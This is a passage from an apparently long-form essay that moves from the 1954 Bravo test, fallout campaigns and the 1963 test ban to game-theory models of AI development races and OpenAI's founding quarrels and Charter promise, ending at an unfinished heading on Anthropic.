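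Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, held a press conference on 31 March to calm the public. Much of what he told reporters about Bravo was misleading, but when one asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be, he said it could be large enough "to take out a city", and added that he meant any city.

People learned of the danger largely by luck. The islanders lived under American administration and could do little more than petition, but the fishermen went home to a country with a free press, no atomic secrecy laws and vivid memories of Hiroshima.

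India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks, arguing that the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking the agreement. Any government that values its lead has the same reason to refuse a pause, however great the danger the pause is meant to reduce.

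### Fallout in the milk

Bertrand Russell, who is said to have argued for attacking the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, now became one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear war. In December 1954 he gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril", which he developed into a statement for scientists to sign. Einstein signed it days before his death. Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos, also signed it. Russell read it to reporters in London on 9 July 1955.

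The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) cited the Bravo test to show how the danger had changed. It warned that fallout from a hydrogen-bomb war could spread death far beyond the targets, making the loss of London, New York and Moscow one of the smaller disasters. It also observed that "mankind" is a vague word, and that people hardly imagine that they and their children are in danger. The manifesto led to a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, the first of many.

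Strontium-90 made the danger to children much easier to imagine. This radioactive product of nuclear explosions behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores it in bones and teeth, where it can cause cancer. It fell on pastures with the rain, cows ate it with the grass, and children drank it in their milk. Scientists had found it in animal bones and milk products by July 1953, before the Bravo test.

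In St Louis, a group of scientists and other residents called the Committee for Nuclear Information asked parents for their children's baby teeth to measure how much fallout from nuclear tests the children had absorbed. Baby teeth form before birth and in infancy, so a tooth that falls out at seven preserves a record of what the child took in years earlier. The *Baby Tooth Survey* booklet urged parents to act quickly because the teeth children were then losing were irreplaceable evidence.

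The physician Louise Reiss directed the project. Volunteers left forms in schools, libraries and drugstores. Dentists and scout groups helped to collect teeth, and each child who gave one received a badge. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the volunteers catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. A laboratory at Washington University's dental school crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a counter shielded by steel from a First World War battleship. The US Public Health Service paid for the laboratory.

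The survey's best-known result is that children born in St Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, says that the survey's findings reached President Kennedy and the Senate and led to the test ban treaty of 1963. Those findings cannot have included the 50-fold figure, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Only earlier results were available, such as a preliminary finding in 1961 that levels had almost tripled since testing began, reported in *Baby Tooth Survey* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented results to the Senate in support of the treaty, as *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts. The survey measured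 exposure and did not show that any child had become ill, but parents could object to strontium in their children's teeth without proof of illness.

By then a large protest movement had spread across North America, Western Europe and Japan. Albert Schweitzer, a doctor famous for his humanitarian work, appealed by radio in 1957 for an end to testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy ran newspaper advertisements in the United States, and 5,000 people attended a meeting of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in February 1958. A few protesters sailed into the test zones. Western governments watched the peace groups, withheld information about radiation and spread some claims they knew were false. Tannenwald thinks this made the campaigners more important, since people had few other sources of facts.

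### The test ban of 1963

In 1958, when President Eisenhower's advisers praised some new hydrogen bombs, he replied that the weapons were "tremendously powerful" but not as powerful as world opinion. Later that year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war, which gave their leaders another strong reason to negotiate.

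The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. No earlier agreement had banned the testing of a weapon. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's borders.

The treaty allowed underground tests partly because a ban on them would have been hard to verify. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but the Americans wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, and the two governments could not agree on how many visits to allow. The treaty therefore banned the tests that foreign governments and ordinary people could most easily notice. Strontium-90 in milk soon declined, although France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere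 for years.

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. Countries have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, most of them underground and most of them after 1963. Underground testing let the superpowers keep developing new warheads without contaminating milk with fallout, which removed the grievance that had brought many people into the protest movement.

### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

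No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald attributes this partly to what she calls a "nuclear taboo", a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. The taboo does not forbid countries to own the weapons or prepare to use them.

The taboo began to form before the Bravo test. Truman had kept the bombs under civilian control, and in 1948 a United Nations commission put them in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", with poison gas and germ weapons. In October 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The administration wanted to treat small nuclear weapons as ordinary ones because they cost less than large armies, and Dulles argued publicly for several years that the distinction between nuclear and ordinary weapons was false.

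Fallout made his task much harder. People who had thought of the bomb as a very large explosive came to see it as something closer to poison, as Groves had feared in 1945. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first. In May 1957 Dulles admitted that world opinion was not ready for their use in local wars, and said that if the United States used them, it would look as ruthless as Germany had.

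Dulles and Eisenhower support Tannenwald's account because they didn't share the taboo, and even resented it, but still felt that it limited what they could do. They also had other reasons for caution, including fear that a small nuclear war would grow into a large one. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that leaders avoided using the bomb mainly out of prudence, and that "tradition" is a better word than "taboo". Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about it as a moral matter, though she accepts that prudence, Soviet propaganda and luck all contributed. She writes that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

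Survey experiments cast doubt on whether the public feels much revulsion at nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans different hypothetical scenarios and found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, which faded when the weapons worked better than conventional ones. In one scenario, described in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a terrorist laboratory in Syria but would kill about 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Thirty-nine per cent preferred the nuclear strike, and 52 per cent said they would approve if they heard about it afterwards.

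*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) adapted Truman's choice to an imaginary war with Iran. Participants could approve a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians or a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience that about 60 per cent approved of the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost as many when it would kill two million.

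These results are compatible with Tannenwald's history, because a president who believes the public would be appalled may hold back even if he is wrong. But they suggest that this restraint could fail if a president learned that the public would support him. People answering a survey see no photographs of the dead, though, and Truman's reaction in August 1945 suggests that such evidence can matter. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, so the participants had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from it.

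Fear of what might happen to Americans affects public opinion more than moral argument does. In an experiment that Sagan and Valentino published in 2025, participants read arguments for and against using nuclear weapons. The warning that an American attack would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies reduced support for using them, even after participants read the counterarguments. Legal and moral objections had much smaller effects, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. In the 1950s, too, fallout in American milk moved the public more than the suffering in Hiroshima did.

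### Why the arsenals kept growing

Public fear helped end most atmospheric testing, led governments to negotiate and made leaders more reluctant to use the bomb, but it did not stop governments from building more. In December 1954, nine months after Bravo, NATO formally adopted plans to use small nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army attacked. By the usual estimates, the world had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads when the test ban was signed and more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. The American total peaked in the late 1960s, and most of the later growth was Soviet.

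Atmospheric tests harmed people who had no part in the Cold War, and scientists could measure the fallout in their food, whereas a warhead in a silo harmed nobody unless someone launched it. Governments could also use the public's fear to justify having more warheads, since the more terrible a Soviet attack would be, the more important it seemed to deter one. Even the taboo against using nuclear weapons was compatible with this argument, because it left countries free to keep them for deterrence.

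After 1963, many of the protesters turned to opposing the Vietnam War. The antinuclear movement returned in the early 1980s, larger than before, when President Reagan seemed to be abandoning arms control and NATO planned to put new missiles in Europe. Tannenwald credits the movement with helping to bring Reagan's administration back to negotiations. The world's arsenals began to shrink only in the second half of the 1980s, as relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved.

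## A mathematical model of a race to build AI

AI developers could understand the danger of their work and still cut corners to finish first, just as governments kept building hydrogen bombs long after they understood what the bombs could do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to work out how much risk developers would take. Several later models of an AI race build on this eight-page paper.

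### How the model works

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the chance of disaster depends only on that team's precautions, because no other team gets to switch on an AI.

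A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds safe AI, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It has two options:

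- It can undercut the leader and win. Its AI then works safely with a probability of about s − Δ, so this option is worth s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works safely with probability s, and the trailing team values that outcome at 1 − e, so this option is worth (1 − e)s.

The trailing team undercuts if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The trailing team's own safety level is s − Δ, so the leader would lose by becoming any more careful. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later derived both teams' safety levels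 as a special case of a more general model.

The table shows what happens when the leader is ahead by 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Trailing team's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The teams are equally skilled and the technology is equally dangerous in every row, so the chance of disaster changes only because the teams feel differently about losing.

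### How belief in a monopoly raises the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity, e, can be high even without hatred if losing would badly harm a country's security. Two countries on fairly good terms would have a high e if each thought the winner could dominate the other for ever. Teams that believe the winner will hold a strategic monopoly therefore have an e close to 1. In the example above, a belief that raises e from 0.2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80 per cent, even if the belief is false, because the teams choose their precautions before anyone finds out what winning is worth.

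The paper gives every team the same e, but the derivation uses only the trailing team's. A leader that doubts the winner would gain a monopoly still has to cut its precautions to stay ahead of a rival that believes it. The leader could let the rival win, but the rival's AI would be less safe. A government that announces it will dominate the world once it has AGI therefore raises its rival's e and reduces the precautions it can take itself without losing the race.

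Fear of disaster, by contrast, lowers e. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. If we rescale these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is still worth 1, then e = W/(1 + C). A team that expects the winner to take everything has W = 1. If it also thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as winning would be good, C is 4 and e is only 0.2, which is low enough for full safety in the example. People who expect the winner to take everything and also think the technology is fairly safe have the highest e.

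*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* extends the model by treating W and C separately. Two states each choose either to pause or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe seems mild compared with losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If it seems bad enough, both pause. Between these extremes, in some cases both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

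The formula s = Δ/e also supports an argument for racing. A bigger lead allows more safety, so a country with a hostile rival might hurry now to have time for tests later. With e = 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent. But the rival can hurry too, and if it keeps up, both countries build AI sooner with the lead and the chance of disaster unchanged.

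A lead may be least reliable as protection against a rival that expects to lose everything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a larger gap makes disaster more likely when enmity is high and less likely when it is low.

### More teams and more information

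In the full model, there are n teams, and chance gives each a capability between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues work out the safety level, which can never exceed 1, in three situations:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
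- If everyone knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

Putting µ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
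| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. In most cases, though, the model implies that persuading teams to merge would make a disaster less likely.

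*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a newer model, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

More surprisingly, knowing about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Cutting precautions always makes a team's AI riskier if it wins, but it may not change who wins. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability therefore has little reason to cut precautions deeply. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it knows that it can only stay in front by doing so.

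When each team knows only its own capability, a very risky AI wins only if all the teams are weak. As µ rises, the chance of that falls much faster than the chance that two strong teams are closely matched. So when skill matters a lot, the race is more dangerous if every team knows all the capabilities. The order can reverse when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if every team knows all the capabilities and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

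"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) describes the case where teams don't know their own capability as close to the real state of AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. AI companies now publish test scores with their new models, so they know more about themselves and each other than the teams in that case do.

### What luck changes

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes wins. They use m, which they call "decisiveness", for how much the score matters. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting precautions, so both states are careful. As m rises towards infinity, the results approach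 those of the 2013 model.

Luck also changes the finding about information. In the main example, which has two hostile states, letting each state see the other's capability makes disaster more likely only when m is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because states that are far apart in capability discover this and compete less.

The paper illustrates the benefit of openness with the race to build long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when they discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

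Races may become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and American spending rose steeply. If AI follows this pattern, developers will be most tempted to cut precautions just before they finish, when their systems are most powerful.

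The model becomes more worrying if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. Safety can be half what it is when only the winner's precautions count, if both states' precautions count equally, neither knows its own capability, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. This version seems closer to how AI is developed, because companies that are slightly behind also build and test powerful systems.

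Knowing more about each other's capabilities can still help rivals who want to slow down together. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once and cannot make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low and don't race when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to pace themselves, because a firm that slows down needs to see that its rival has slowed down too.

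### The prisoner's dilemma

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this view in a table. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to country A, and the second is its value to country B.

| | B holds back | B races |
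|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the numbers in three steps. They lower the value of both countries racing, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. They lower the value of racing alone, because the winner might not get a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the value of both countries holding back, because cooperation could reduce the remaining dangers.

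| Outcome for one country | Original dilemma | With shared catastrophic risk | With doubt about a decisive advantage | With gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shared catastrophic risk makes the race worse but does not change the order of the outcomes, so each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Doubt about a decisive advantage creates a tie between racing alone and holding back together, but racing is still never the worse choice. In the last column only, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none leaves to chase a hare. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the race is self-defeating, also think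 that superintelligence creates this kind of trust problem.

The numbers are the authors' judgements, and only their order is meant to matter. A country that expected to rule the world if it alone raced might rate that outcome 6, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma even with the gains from cooperation included.

The risk of catastrophe alone would change the order if a race between both countries were worse than letting the rival win. The paper mentions this possibility, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. But a rival that races alone could also cause extinction, so holding back helps only if a second racer adds a lot of danger or if the rival might follow the example. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but in its view no rival is certain to.

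### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, works out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

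If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the country accelerates and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both countries can safely stay at the normal pace, as long as each expects the other to.

In the model, the loser gets at least a little, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the loser gets nothing. Suppose winning is worth 100 and the slower country wins 20 per cent of the time. Accelerating alone then gains 0.3 × 100, or 30, before subtracting anything for the danger. The table shows the results for two levels of danger, and for a loser that gets 60.

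| Outcome for one country | Loser gets 0, danger costs 20 | Loser gets 0, danger costs 40 | Loser gets 60, danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 60 | 40 | 72 |
| Neither accelerates | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Both accelerate | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| It stays slow alone | 0 | −20 | 48 |

A danger that reduces payoffs by 20 is not enough to stop either country from racing when the loser gets nothing, but it is enough when the loser gets 60. Countries that stop believing the winner would have a monopoly can therefore cooperate without fearing AI more than they did before.

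The last two rows, however, show that if the rival accelerates, a country does better by accelerating too in all three cases. Both countries already face the danger by then, so its size no longer affects the choice. Fear of AI can keep a race from starting, but in this model it doesn't give a country reason to drop out alone.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. While AGI seems far away, the ordinary profits from AI matter most, and countries that prosper at the normal pace have a reason to keep to it. If one country breaks an agreement to keep that pace, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. As AGI gets closer, future profits and punishments matter less and the prize matters more. Agreements are therefore easier to keep early on, and each country needs a reliable way to check what the other is doing.

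Both countries in the main model agree on how large the prize and the danger are, and neither can attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds powerful new weapons and preemptive strikes, which make the competition worse. Root finds that growing risks to both countries could still create conditions for cooperation.

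### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, is much gloomier. This early version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out the payoffs behind its claim that even an enormous shared danger slows nobody down. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and disaster costs every player D. Launching costs I, and the player that does not launch gets a share S of the value. The two choices are worth:

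- **Launching first:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Letting the rival launch:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Launching first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, launching it takes 10 off the launcher's payoff, the chance that it is safe is 80 per cent, and both players lose 1,000 in a disaster. Launching is then worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, while letting the rival launch is worth −200. Each player therefore rushes to launch a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". Even if each player lost a million in a disaster, launching first would still be worth 70 more than letting the rival launch.

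Under nuclear deterrence, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI model, a player that holds back still faces the disaster because its rival launches an AGI instead.

The gloomy result depends heavily on that assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* says the RAND model describes the time before a race starts, while its own describes a race already under way. Under RAND's figures, too, danger cannot deter a country whose rival is already accelerating. But if the rival might also wait, or would build a safer system, waiting makes a disaster less likely and the size of the disaster matters again. In *Racing to the Precipice*, fear of disaster makes teams more careful because undercutting a rival means launching a less safe AI than the rival would have.

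Sharing the prize would also get the players out of the suicide region. If the loser got half the value, neither player would gain by launching first. In the example, a share of about 44 per cent is enough. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a binding promise to share the profits from AGI. But a winner with a strategic monopoly could break its promise, so a rival that feared such a monopoly would have little reason to trust the clause.

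Another suggestion is to monitor rivals. A leader that knows its rival is years away from launching can finish its tests without worrying about coming second. Near the end of the race, though, a trailing team that sees the leader about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would slow the race. It might convince the players that AI is more dangerous than they thought, but D would still cancel out. A disaster would help only if it led governments to change the rules, for example by making developers pay for harm or share the prize. The Bravo test fits this fairly well, since the outcry over it helped bring about a test ban but did not get rid of hydrogen bombs.

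The risk of a disaster could speed up the race if each developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. With the other numbers unchanged, its incentive to go first grows from 70 to 170. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000, the incentive would grow to 1,070. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium". The developers who fear AI most then have the strongest incentive to build it first, and each rival can believe that it is the careful one. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' work in this way.

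## The founding of OpenAI as a check on Google

OpenAI began with the idea that AGI would be safer if someone other than Google developed it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made this email and many others public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

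Google had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London laboratory, the year before. Musk testified at the trial in 2026 that Google had held all the money, computers and talent for AI at that time, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species.

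The founders wanted to spread AI widely, but they expected to make the hard decisions themselves. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". That autumn Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a journalist's list of the trial exhibits.

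Greg Brockman, another founder, said in March 2016 that spreading AI would make people safer because many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if nobody pulls far ahead. In January an acquaintance had warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, partly agreed. If AI suddenly became very powerful, he wrote, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. The possibility of an intelligence explosion, which was the best reason to fear a Google monopoly, was therefore also a reason not to give everyone the means to prevent one.

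OpenAI had to compete with DeepMind from its first day. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had concluded that progress depended on very large experiments. He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and he wanted exclusive use of a new chip to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI's founders now hoped to gain the kind of lead they had set out to prevent. They could not pay for the hardware with donations, so they discussed creating a for-profit company and had to settle who would control it.

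### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

One proposal in September 2017 gave Musk 51 per cent of the new company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each. Musk said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it was very important to him. OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", they wrote, and they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They therefore thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being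 chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018, having warned that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". Around that time his adviser Shivon Zilis urged him in a text message to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she called the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at zero, unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." OpenAI blacked out the name in the version it published,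 but the trial exhibit in The Tech Emails Files shows it.

OpenAI's resources did change dramatically. In 2019 it created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money, and it took billions of dollars from Microsoft. In 2020 Altman defended the partnership to Musk by saying that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without such sums. Fear of Google had made OpenAI depend on Microsoft. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. General Groves had greatly overestimated how long America's atomic lead would last, and Musk made a similar mistake about a rival's lead in AI.

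At the 2026 trial, Brockman recalled Musk saying that Hassabis should not be the "Dictator of AGI", and said he himself had thought the same about Musk, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman testified that Musk had suggested control of OpenAI might pass to his children, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court that the first company to reach AGI would have a large and growing lead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

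Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes leaders who set out to prevent a monopoly and were soon consumed by power struggles. The emails support this, but they do not show that the fear of monopoly was a pretence. The founders expressed that fear to each other years before anyone sued, although Altman was also seeking money from Musk at the time. Someone who sincerely believes that the first company to build AGI could rule the world has an especially strong reason to care who runs that company and to distrust anyone else who wants to run it.

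### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that communist rule would be better than nuclear war. OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race, because it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

OpenAI turned this into a public promise in its Charter that April. It wrote that it was concerned the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

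In the 2013 race model's terms, the clause amounts to a promise of very low enmity towards careful rivals, since OpenAI would hardly mind if they won. Rivals who believed this promise would have less reason to cut their own precautions. The clause would also leave one fewer competitor in the race.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause and could easily avoid doing so. The Charter doesn't specify who judges whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI could also decide that the rival was not ahead. The people making these judgements work for a company that would lose enormously by stopping. The race is also likely to be closest, and trust lowest, when the clause should apply.

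OpenAI nevertheless continued to cite the promise. When it created the for-profit company in 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the promise among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April, left out the promise to step aside for a safer project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the new statement offers something weaker than the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, and companies could do that and then resume competing.

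It has also become harder to say when a rival would be close to AGI, and a promise to help that rival means little if nobody has to decide what AGI is. In September 2026 Brockman ended a briefing on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. A separate clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once said that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the history of that clause, which the companies dropped in April 2026.

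### Anthropic and its 2023 prediction

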